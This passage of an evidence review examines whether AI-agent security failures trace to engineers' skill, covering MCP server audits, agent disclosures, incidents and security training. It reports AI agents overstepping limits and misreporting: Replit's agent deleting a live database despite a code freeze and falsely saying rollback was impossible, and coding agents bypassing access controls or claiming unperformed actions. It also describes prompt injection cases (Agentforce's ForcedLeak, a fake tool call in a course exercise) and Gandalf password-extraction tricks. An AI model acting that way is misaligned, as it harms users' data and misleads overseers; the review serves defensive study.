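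A quick response to a reported flaw isn't always a good one. Shi and colleagues describe a tool for converting web pages whose maintainers added a check on addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still get around it. Zha and colleagues reported a flaw in a popular browser automation server and were initially told it was out of scope, but a later patch fixed the same behaviour. Response times therefore reflect a combination of maintainers' skill, spare time and willingness.

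Downstream engineers who connect these servers inherit any remaining flaws, with little warning. Shi and colleagues read the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers and found that only 7% mentioned any security restriction or guidance against misuse. An engineer who wants to know what an order lookup tool can really do has to read its code or test it.

### The tools on developers' own computers

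Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) covers the setups engineers use to write software. Snyk sells security tools, and the article promotes its product for controlling AI coding agents. The developers studied included early adopters of that product, so they may not be typical.

About half of the developers (50.8%) had at least one MCP server installed. Of those developers, 1 in 7 had at least one security finding and 1 in 12 had one rated high or critical, which is about 7% and 4% of all the developers. Even 4% would be a lot of people if it held across the profession.

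Snyk also reports 392 confirmed cases of prompt injection in tool descriptions, which a model reads when it decides what to call. One popular tool could account for many of these cases, so the count doesn't show how many different tools were involved or how many developers were affected.

These servers mostly support the developer's own coding assistant and aren't part of a product. They still matter to the shop because its engineer may keep the live payment key on the same computer. If a malicious tool can read that key, restricting the refund agent won't protect the key. The scan can reveal that an engineer installed something risky, but not whether they checked it first or their employer had approved it.

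### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 finished products selected from 95 candidates. All 30 are prominent agents that people could use without software engineering skills. The index records 45 pieces of information about each, including eight on safety. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with the companies, and didn't test how the agents behaved.

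Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing a system's risks and safety test results. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from model providers, which had already published similar documents for their models. The AI Agent Index website lists ten agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so none of the 20 agents from other developers had its own card.

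Information was missing for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer criticises companies that focus on the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on it. His criticism seems fair, because a model's system card can't describe the tools and permissions that another company adds later.

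Missing documents don't prove that safeguards are missing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they couldn't find any public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had an outside firm try to break into its agent product but published neither the methods nor the results. Companies may also share test reports privately with customers. Only 23% of the companies contacted had responded by publication, so the researchers could fill few gaps by asking them. A published system card also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work.

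Of the 30 products, the 13 for businesses matter most to downstream engineers, because many are platforms on which customers build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues found that these platforms generally offer customers guardrails as optional modules. On HubSpot's platform, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. Because platform developers can't foresee every use and their customers can't inspect the model, an engineer at either company who assumes the other has handled safety may leave a risk unaddressed without either company noticing.

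### From a system back to its engineer

None of these methods was designed to assess an individual. The table shows what each could reveal about an engineer's skill and what result it would give for Amira's agent, which uses an administrator's account and relies on an instruction in the prompt.

| Method | What it can reveal about skill | What it would make of Amira's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a project's code | Which controls and tests the team included | Finds her instruction, but may not reveal what the account can do |
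| Scanning live servers | Whether the team left something exposed to strangers | Finds nothing if the order system is on a private network |
| Static analysis | Repeated coding errors and dangerous combinations of tools | May find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the account's permissions |
| Tracking responses to reports | Whether the maintainers can and will repair a flaw | Has nothing to track, because outsiders can't examine the agent |
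| Scanning developers' computers | Which outside tools the engineer has accepted | Lists her MCP servers, but not the agent's permissions |
| Reading public documents | What the company chooses to disclose | Finds nothing, because few shops publish safety documents |

All six methods could miss her mistake. When a method does find a fault, it can't establish who was responsible, and the engineer may even have objected to it. Open-source projects usually record who changed each line, so researchers could ask those people what they knew about the risk and what training they had received, but none of these studies reports doing so.

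## What do incidents reveal about gaps in engineering skill?

Incidents show which engineering decisions led to harm or came close to it, while code reviews and scans also turn up many weaknesses that never hurt anyone. Five well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve applications from companies other than the main model providers. Two caused confirmed harm, and in the other three, security researchers reported a flaw before any known abuse.

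### A deleted database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs applications from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for SaaStr, a community for software businesses, when it deleted the live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing. By SaaStr's count, he had also warned it eleven times in capital letters.

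The agent could delete SaaStr's records because the development and live versions of the application shared one database. SaaStr accepts some of the blame because it never suspected this. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr therefore lost time but apparently no records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit says the agent now works on the development database and reads live data through a read-only copy. That limit holds whatever the model outputs, unlike a warning in capital letters. Replit's engineers could have set this limit earlier, for every customer at once. Lemkin could have asked which database the agent was using, but someone who buys a tool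 because they don't write code may not know to ask. Amira's refund agent has the same weakness, since it can delete live records and the only safeguard is an instruction not to.

This incident is unusual in having experimental evidence about its cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt it offline in two versions that differed only in whether the project's tests used the live database or a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 where they used a temporary one. With only 15 sessions, the true rate with a temporary database could be as high as 20%, but the gap is still large.

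SaaStr describes an agent that ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, whereas the agents in the rebuild did the damage by running tests while fixing a bug. The rebuild is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but it can't establish what happened at SaaStr.

Similar accidents have happened since. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in Cursor, a coding tool, wiped a company's database in nine seconds. The article describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator, although a different company makes Cursor. This error would mislead readers about whose engineers could have prevented the accident.

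### Stolen keys to other companies' data

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, sold by Salesloft. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, by giving it OAuth tokens that gave access to their Salesforce accounts.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

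The intrusion had begun months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the security firm Mandiant found the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June and downloaded code. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. When CyberScoop reported on the findings, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account, so outsiders could not identify the first mistake.

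Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed the application from its marketplace. Better protection for the tokens might have prevented the theft. Engineers at the customer companies could have limited the damage by narrowing what Drift's connection could read, since a sales chat agent probably doesn't need to export every support case. They could also have kept passwords out of those cases. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone manipulated the chat agent's model.

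### Three flaws that researchers found first

McHire is a recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Its chatbot, Olivia, built by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' contact details and shift preferences and gives them a personality test. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe examining McHire in June 2025. They tried prompt injection, but it failed because Olivia seemed to choose from a fixed list of responses. They then logged in to a test restaurant's administrator account using 123456 as both the username and the password.

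Once inside, they found that the server would return any applicant's record without checking whether the applicant had applied to that restaurant. The two flaws made more than 64 million applicants' data accessible. But in a blog post that Krebs on Security (2025) quotes, Paradox.ai wrote that the researchers had viewed and downloaded only five chats containing candidates' information, and that its records showed no other outsider using the account. The company disabled the password within two hours of the report and had fixed both flaws by the next evening.

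Deleting the test account would have removed this way in, and checking that each user was allowed to see the record they requested would have protected applicants even if someone else's password leaked. Nobody had used the account since 2019, and the company's annual penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, had missed it. Paradox.ai called the case isolated. But Krebs on Security found that malware had stolen a Paradox.ai developer's passwords that same month, and that the developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for several large customers' accounts. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

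Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, had a similar problem. Its founder said that AI had written all of its code. On 31 January 2026, the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change almost everything in Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the exposed data included access keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts.

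Moltbook used a database service called Supabase, which gives each website a public key. That key is safe to expose if the engineer also sets rules for which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. An attacker could have used this ordinary database error to plant prompt injections in posts that thousands of agents were reading, although Wiz reports no sign that anyone did.

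The repair took a little over three hours and several attempts. The first fix secured some of the tables but left private messages unprotected and public posts open to editing. Wiz later found more exposed tables. Someone who understood the missing rules would probably have checked every table after the first report. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other applications written by AI. Wiz benefits from this claim because it sells security products, but the flaw is easy to verify.

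In the fifth case, the central problem was prompt injection. Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. Some of these companies had a web form where strangers could ask for a sales call, and what they typed was stored in the same records. The security firm Noma showed that someone could hide instructions in the form, and that an agent reading the record later could send customers' data to an outside address. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma told Salesforce about the flaw, called ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025 and that it scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

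Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes what attackers could have stolen but doesn't report a theft. By 8 September, Salesforce had restricted the addresses to which agents could send data and had recovered an expired web domain that an attacker might have used, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. An engineer at a customer company could also have treated text from the form as untrusted and denied the agent that read it access to other customers' records. The design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are based on the same principle.

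### How much of this required knowledge of AI?

The table sorts the five cases by cause. A case can have several causes, because harm often needs both a mistake and excessive access.

| Case | Confirmed harm | Main causes | Decision that would have prevented or limited it | Did it require knowledge of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Live database deleted, later recovered | Excessive permissions, missing approval, model error | Give the agent its own database | Partly |
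| Drift | Data stolen from many companies | Ordinary security error, probably excessive permissions | Protect the tokens and narrow what they open | No |
| McHire | None known beyond the researchers' access | Ordinary security errors | Delete the test account and check who may see each record | No |
| Moltbook | None known beyond the researchers' access | Ordinary security error | Set the database's access rules | No |
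| Agentforce | None known | Prompt injection | Stop an agent that reads strangers' text from sending data outside | Yes |

Only the Agentforce flaw clearly required AI-specific knowledge to avoid. The Replit case is harder to classify. Engineers were separating development from live data before language models existed, and one who did so out of habit would have been safe. But someone used to working with people might reasonably expect eleven warnings to be enough, and would need to know about AI to realize that a model can ignore them all.

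McHire's chatbot, Olivia, withstood prompt injection, the attack that specialists worry about most. Limiting it to set responses was good AI security, or at least had the same effect, but the staff login page accepted the password 123456. A course that covered only prompt injection would have helped with one of the five cases.

These preventive decisions are much easier to see afterwards, and it is rarely clear from public reports why nobody made them at the time. Moltbook's founder may have lacked awareness, never having heard of database access rules. Paradox.ai's engineers surely knew that 123456 was a bad password, so they more likely failed to keep track of old accounts. Training them in password security wouldn't have helped much with that, but checking a list of every live account twice a year probably would have.

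Five cases chosen because they are well documented can't show how common each cause is. Larger collections are better for this, although they have their own biases.

### Accidents and attacks in larger collections

Wang and colleagues collected 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Real-world harm occurred in 72 of those they analysed, and 62 of the 72 had no attacker. Only 2 of the 72 involved prompt injection, compared with 76 of 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated without real victims.

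Prompt injection is prominent in demonstrations but rare in reports of actual harm, so an engineer who relies on either source alone could misjudge the danger. Security researchers look for attacks as part of their job, which adds to the number of demonstrations. Actual harm is also easier to notice in some cases than in others. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, but a company may never notice that a hidden instruction made its agent leak a record. As with OWASP's ranking, a low incident count doesn't establish how serious the threat is.

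The figures depend just as much on how an incident is defined. Wang and colleagues counted only events in which an agent acted through a tool. The exposed records at McHire and Moltbook wouldn't qualify, because the agents there didn't cause the exposure. The count therefore leaves out most of the ordinary security errors that dominate the table above.

Their experiments are more informative about skill than their counts. They built 108 replications of 96 incidents, each with a matched version that lacked only the reported cause. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions when the cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. In the incidents without an attacker, the agents did the assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a shared database.

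Adding a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. When the user had to confirm the action, the models caused no harm. But an engineer has to recognise a hazard before writing such a warning, and can often then remove the hazard instead. Threat modelling therefore seems the most valuable of the six abilities for preventing accidents as well as attacks.

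Language models built the replications from public reports and filled in missing details with neutral defaults, so the replications test only a plausible version of each incident. Wang and colleagues also favoured incidents with detailed sources, which may differ from those that companies describe in a single sentence.

### What 547 coding failures had in common

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked more closely at coding agents. They collected 16,586 public problem reports from the GitHub pages of 13 coding tools and models, including Anthropic's Claude Code. They used votes from three language models to pick out 789 reports of possible safety failures. The first author and two trained annotators read these and confirmed 547.

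Annotators labelled each failure's type, contributing factors, severity and consequences, and a failure could have several labels. In two trial rounds, their agreement with the first author scored 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This makes the labels more trustworthy than most in this field, although the trials covered only 69 reports.

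The most common failure was breaking a user's instruction or constraint, which happened in 221 of the 547 cases (40%). Destructive operations came next with 134 cases, followed by 100 in which the agent got around access controls or acted without authorisation. In 86 cases, the agent reported an action or an investigation without evidence that it had happened, much as Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. An engineer who monitors an agent by reading its own reports would miss such failures, so engineers need to check the database or files directly.

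Conventional precautions would have been enough to prevent some of these accidents. One agent set up a cloud database costing $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. A spending alert would have revealed the problem in the first month. Another agent, while investigating an authorisation error, found live credentials in a file on the developer's computer and used them in a way that exposed them in outside logs. The model made a poor choice, but keeping live credentials out of that file would have prevented the exposure.

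Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures (60%) as high or critical in severity. That share doesn't carry over to all of coding agents' mistakes, because people rarely file a public report about a trivial annoyance and the researchers removed bugs without operational impact. Over 65% of the failures arose in bug fixing and setup, but developers may use agents most for those jobs. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the chance of failure for any task.

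They also found it hard to separate the model's errors from faults in the software around it. In a sample of 15 cases, they attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the software. Even if those 15 had been a random sample of all the failures, the 95% confidence interval for the software's share would run from about 20% to 64%. It may also be a mistake to attribute each incident to only one of the two, since a model can ignore an instruction and the software can fail to block the result in the same incident. And model providers make several of these tools, so downstream engineers didn't cause many of the faults.

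### How incident databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that accepts reports of harm, mostly from the press, and groups reports of the same event. The OECD's incident monitor groups news stories and also includes hazards, events that could have led to harm. Both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and that almost all of those come from reports in English.

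MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, is developing a confidential incident repository, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which suggests that working with MITRE could make samples more representative. Companies might share incidents there that they would never publish. The counts would still depend on how much each company reports, so one that reports every near miss would look worse than one that reports nothing. Aviation has faced this problem for decades. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting scheme, warns users not to estimate the total frequency of incidents from its reports.

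*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six conditions for an incident to appear in a public incident database: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and then the report must be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. The biases at each stage multiply. Suppose a dramatic database deletion has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a series of small wrong refunds has a 50% chance. The deletion would have a 53% chance of appearing in the incident database (0.9⁶), and the refunds 1.6% (0.5⁶). If the two were equally common, the incident database would contain about 34 deletions for every series of wrong refunds.

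### Why the counts can't give a failure rate

Incident databases don't provide enough information to calculate a failure rate. They include only an unknown share of failures and don't record how many agents or tasks could have failed. Suppose reports double in a year while the number of agents triples. If the share of failures reported stays the same, the failure rate per agent has fallen by a third. If that share has halved, the number of failures has quadrupled and the rate has risen by a third.

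Reporting seems to shift over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Legal duties to report could eventually make coverage more even.

How researchers build a collection can also determine its headline figures. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates to get 487 records. The share of cases with actual harm depends on how they became public, as the table shows.

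| How the case became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involved actual harm, but adding another hundred demonstrations would lower that figure without making any agent safer. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved actual harm, and the share rose to 31% when the 75 records from the largest source, a security website, were removed. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to estimate failure rates from their registry.

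Even a record that reaches a database may be wrong. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covered reports that an agent had erased the final cut of a Swedish reality series, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error. They checked 253 incidents against more detailed sources. Of these, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name, and 2 conflicted with those sources.

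These collections also don't reliably show who built what. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, links each one to the AI system's provider and deployer but generally not to the company that supplied the underlying model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, doesn't record the provider or the deployer at all. Researchers would have to go back to the original reports to count the incidents in applications built by downstream engineers, and some of those reports name the wrong company.

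## Do courses and practical training change what engineers build?

In an afternoon, a teacher could explain most of the decisions that would have prevented these incidents, but it's harder to establish whether engineers taught this way go on to build safer agents. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that trained people who build applications on language models and then checked what they built. The nearest evidence comes from university courses, attack games and experiments on ordinary software, and the most useful of those experiments are six to eight years old.

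### A course in which students attack agents

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that Portland State University ran in the spring and autumn of 2024. Students first compare models, then build simple applications and agents with LangChain, a popular framework, and then attack applications like the ones they have built. They spend the rest of the course, which is the larger part, using language models for security work such as analysing malicious code.

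One exercise starts with a database agent that takes four lines of code to set up, because LangChain supplies the tools. A user can ask it for someone's password hash, the scrambled form in which a system stores a password, or ask it to delete the whole table of users, which it will do. Students then work with a version whose only tool runs one fixed lookup and accepts only letters and digits as a username. A request to delete the table fails because the agent has no tool that can do it.

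That is a small example of least privilege, and it would prevent accidents as well as attacks. The repair stops the two attacks in the exercise, but the agent will still give anyone any user's password hash, because nothing checks who is asking. Carroll and Curry found the same kind of fault at McHire. A student who took the repaired agent as a model of a secure one would copy this flaw, so a teacher could make finding it the next exercise.

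In another exercise, the agent can search a set of documents and run commands on a computer. A user asks about Bulbasaur, a Pokémon, and the search returns a document listing its abilities. One line of the list imitates the format of the agent's own tool calls, so the agent runs the command in it. The command only fetches a web page, but an attacker could have chosen a more harmful one. Current models would probably resist such a crude imitation, though the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering a powerful tool in this way.

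Feng and Baker-Robinson write that breaking applications gives students a deeper awareness of security, but they report no test of what students knew or built afterwards. *From Texts to Shields* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a workshop report from New York University, draws six lessons for engineers from what appears to be the same course, such as being sceptical of a model's output and expecting the technology to change. These are sensible conclusions for a teacher to reach, but they don't measure what students learned either.

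All of the security exercises also involve an attacker, but most cases of real harm in Wang and colleagues' collection did not. A course could cover both kinds of case with little extra work by asking students what their agent would do with an honest but ambiguous email.

*Aware but Unprepared* (2025) describes a way to measure what students do when nobody has told them to look for flaws. The teacher gives students programming tasks and an AI coding assistant, without telling them it has been altered to suggest insecure code. Software logs whether they accept, change or reject its suggestions, and each student later receives an individual report. The method was designed for ordinary code, but a teacher could adapt it to agents. For example, the teacher could provide an MCP server for a shop's orders that includes a delete function, then check which students disable that function.

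### What Gandalf players practise

Practice ranges and attack games let people break systems without hurting anyone. One of the best known is Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) report in *Gandalf the Red* that more than a million people have played it since May 2023. The researchers work for Lakera, the AI security company that made the game.

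The model's instructions contain the password. On the first level, they don't tell the model to keep it secret. The second level adds a short instruction not to reveal it. The next three levels each add one more defence: a filter that blocks messages containing certain words, a second model call that judges whether the player is acting suspiciously, or a longer and more detailed instruction. The final level combines all three. Players can get past the word filter by, for example, asking for the password backwards.

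In October and November 2024, Lakera ran a version of the game with 15,448 players, randomly varying the model, the type of task and the order of the three middle levels. Everyone who reached the final level had already beaten each of its defences separately, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% beat the combination, depending on the task. This is good evidence for using several defences together, but it's less reassuring for a shop whose defences many people might attack. If 100 such players each had an independent 2.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 95% (1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰).

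The experiment compares defences and doesn't test whether players become better engineers. There are reasons to doubt that much of their skill carries over. Gandalf only works as a game if the model can read the password, whereas an engineer should keep a real secret away from the model altogether. The defences are all instructions and filters, so players never restrict an account or cap a payment. Players also have no reason to care about honest users, but a designer has to weigh how defences affect them. Pfister and colleagues found that the stronger instructions made the model's replies to ordinary requests shorter, even when it didn't refuse them.

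Engineers might carry a distrust of prompt instructions over into their work. Someone who has got a model to ignore its instructions in ten minutes is less likely to rely, as Amira did, on a sentence in the prompt to protect a database. Unpleasant surprises at work seem to have a similar effect. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a developer who took away a coding agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes. Several developers in that study had worked out such limits without guidance from their employers. They were protecting their own code, though, and might be less careful with a customer's data.

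### What happens when someone asks for security

Training can only help to the extent that missing knowledge is the problem. A series of experiments on password storage gives the best indication of how much missing knowledge matters. The experiments concern ordinary web applications and date from 2018 to 2020, before engineers were building today's agents. To store a password safely, a developer saves a hash, the result of a calculation that is hard to reverse, and adds a random value called a salt so that identical passwords get different hashes.

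In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018), 40 computer science students spent up to eight hours building the sign-up page of a social network. The researchers told half of them to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy programming tools are to use. Many students who stored passwords insecurely said they would have done better for a real employer. So in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019), the researchers posed as a start-up and hired freelancers for a similar job. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were in a study.

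| Experiment | Participants | Secure when not asked | Secure when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naiakshina and colleagues (2018) | Students in a laboratory | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) | Freelancers who believed the job was real | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Danilova and colleagues (2020) | Freelancers who knew it was a study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

Asking for security made a large difference each time. In the 2019 experiment, it multiplied the odds of a secure first submission by 6.55, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 37. Some of that effect may come from who took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 25 of 51 freelancers accepted, compared with 23 of 32 when it didn't, so people who knew little about security may have declined.

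The follow-up messages in 2019 help to distinguish what freelancers knew from what they did. When a freelancer submitted a system that stored passwords as readable text, the supposed start-up asked them to store the passwords securely. Of the 18 who received this message, 12 then did so by the researchers' standard, so they could apparently have done it from the start. The other six used encryption, which anyone with the key can undo, or Base64, an encoding that can be reversed without a key. One freelancer who used Base64 said the result was "very tough to decrypt".

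The standard for "secure" was low, however, because any hash counted, including MD5, an outdated method that lets attackers test guesses very quickly. Of the 12 who fixed their code, eight scored only 1 or 2 out of 7 for quality. With a pass mark of 5, first submissions from 6 of the 21 freelancers who were asked would have passed, compared with 2 of the 21 who weren't. Asking got people to try, and their knowledge determined how well they did.

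The students' explanations also point to both causes. Of the 20 who weren't asked, eight didn't know that hashing and salting mattered, while others said security wasn't part of the task or that getting the page to work came first. Students who had taken more security classes did not do significantly better, but the confidence interval runs from odds about 70% lower to odds seven times higher, so the experiment could easily have missed a large benefit.

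### The limits of a general request

Asking engineers to write secure code helps only with the risks they then think of. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 freelancers build a small link-sharing website and asked all of them to pay attention to security. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. Among the working solutions, 40% of those written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% and 20% in the two Gemini groups.

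Yet at least 93% of the solutions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Most web developers have heard that passwords need protection, but far fewer seem to think of forged requests. Similarly, a shop that asked for "a secure refund agent" might get one that stores its keys carefully but has no defence against forged approvals.

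In a study by Jost and colleagues, freelancers with security experience had slightly lower odds of passing each security check (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.10). This doesn't show that training fails, because they counted courses, certificates, jobs and spare-time projects together as experience and didn't assign it at random. But it is a reason not to treat a course on someone's CV as evidence of what they will build.

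Engineers increasingly leave the coding to AI, so a request for secure code may have to reach the coding agent too. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) had two coding tools build 100 specified web applications with and without a fixed block of security requirements, for a total of 400 applications. The paper treats a drop in scanner-reported weaknesses as unsurprising and also examines whether the effect depends on the tool. If a pasted paragraph gives much of the benefit of a course, employers should use it. But a scanner that analyzes code may not detect that an AI agent's account can delete every order.

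Giving people lists of requirements has also tended not to work well. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), another study of password storage, found that developers' knowledge of good practice was out of date. It argues that telling developers what they must do isn't working, and that they need mechanisms that are easy to use.

### Flaws planted in students' own code

Teachers have long suspected that students ignore security flaws in textbook examples because the code isn't theirs. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) used a language model to plant security flaws in the final-project code of 71 students in software engineering or database courses. The instructor checked the results and picked one for each student. A randomly chosen group saw the flaw in their own code, and the rest saw a textbook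 example of the same kind of flaw.

All the students then answered twelve survey questions, and the groups differed significantly on only one. Students who saw their own code reported less confusion (1.93 against 2.37 on a five-point scale). If the questions were independent and there were no real differences, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹²). The reported effect size, a correlation of 2.53, is impossible because correlations can't exceed 1. The other statistics suggest it was about 0.3.

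Frazier and Damevski report that students who saw their own code gave consistently higher ratings for learning but lower ratings for understanding and confidence. Many students described the exercise as eye-opening. Nobody tested their code afterwards, so the study can't show whether they write code with fewer flaws.

*Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024) has a better outcome measure because it tests what people can do by themselves after practice. Junior developers wrote ten functions, repaired five flawed samples with one of two analysis tools, and then wrote the same ten functions again without help. Both groups had a tool, so the comparison shows which tool teaches more but not how much either adds to ordinary practice. Rewriting the same functions minutes or hours later is also much easier than remembering the lesson on a different job.

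### A separate course, or part of every course?

The Portland course is a standalone course, while Frazier and Damevski added their exercise to courses students were already taking. Li and colleagues favour training designed for particular roles. None of them compares these approaches, so the choice among them has to be based on argument rather than comparative evidence.

A separate course has room for exercises that need preparation. For example, students can't understand the Bulbasaur attack until they know how an agent calls tools, and a database lecturer may not have the time or knowledge to teach that. But an optional course attracts people who already care about security, while material in the ordinary curriculum reaches everyone, including students who will later connect an agent to a shop's orders without thinking of it as security work.

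Most of the content probably fits best in the ordinary curriculum, since only one of the five incidents clearly required knowledge of AI. Database access rules, restricted accounts and separate test data belong in introductory courses on databases and software engineering. A short module on agents could then cover prompt injection and the design patterns. A term-long course on AI safety would need evidence that it adds enough to justify the time.

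Neither approach helps the millions of engineers who have already left university. In *Training developers to code securely*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) found little analysis of what makes good security training for working developers. Employers have little evidence to guide them when they buy courses, whether to prepare staff for a certificate or to meet a legal duty on AI literacy.

### A trial that would settle it

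A useful trial would measure whether engineers know how to limit an agent separately from whether they do so unprompted. Researchers could recruit 700 engineers who build agents and randomly assign half of them to a two-day security course in which they build a refund agent, attack it and repair it. The other half would take an equally long course on making agents faster and cheaper, and get the security course after the trial.

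Six months later, everyone would do a paid job with a different example, such as an agent that changes hotel bookings, so that nobody could pass by copying the course's solution. As in Amira and Ben's building task, they could use their normal AI coding assistants, and using an administrator's key would be the quickest way to finish. Researchers would ask a random half of each group, in the brief, to make the agent secure, and would give the rest the same brief without that request. They could tell participants that the job is a study of how people build agents, since the freelancers who knew they were in a study behaved much like those who didn't.

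Markers who didn't know which course anyone had taken would replace the model with a short script that attempts every harmful action the tools allow, such as cancelling a stranger's booking. The script avoids the variation between runs that makes agents hard to test. An agent would pass if its limits blocked every attempt, and an approval step would count only if the software actually waited for a person. The markers would then restore the model and send it honest and hostile messages, repeating each one many times. They would report the share of honest requests the agent completed, so that one that refuses everything wouldn't look like a success.

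About a fifth of the freelancers who weren't asked for security stored passwords securely. If 20% of untrained engineers with the plain brief also passed, the trial would need about 140 people in each of the four groups, or 560 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. Recruiting 700 would allow for a fifth to drop out. At the €200 the freelancers received in 2019, the 560 building jobs would cost €112,000, plus the courses and the marking. If trained and untrained engineers both passed 20% of the time, the trial would rule out a benefit of more than about 9 percentage points from that course.

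| Result | What an employer should do |
|---|---|
| Trained engineers do better with either brief | Buy the course |
| Trained engineers do better only when the brief asks for security | Buy the course and write security into every brief |
| The request helps, but the course doesn't | Spend the money on better briefs and reviews |
| Neither helps | Change the tools and accounts that engineers start with |

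Researchers would need about twice as many people to tell the top two rows apart reliably, because they would have to compare the course's effect under one brief with its effect under the other. Freelancers would be the easiest to recruit, but a later trial should randomise whole teams inside companies, where a manager may still press a trained engineer to launch the agent quickly.

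## What do professional certificates test?

Nobody seems to have run a trial like that, but employers still have to decide whom to trust with a refund agent. Many look for a certificate, which usually shows that the holder passed an exam. Anthropic, AWS (Amazon's cloud computing business) and the chipmaker NVIDIA sell exams to people who build agents, and each company's exam covers products it sells.

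| Exam | Format | Price | Valid for | Weight of domains named for safety, security or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
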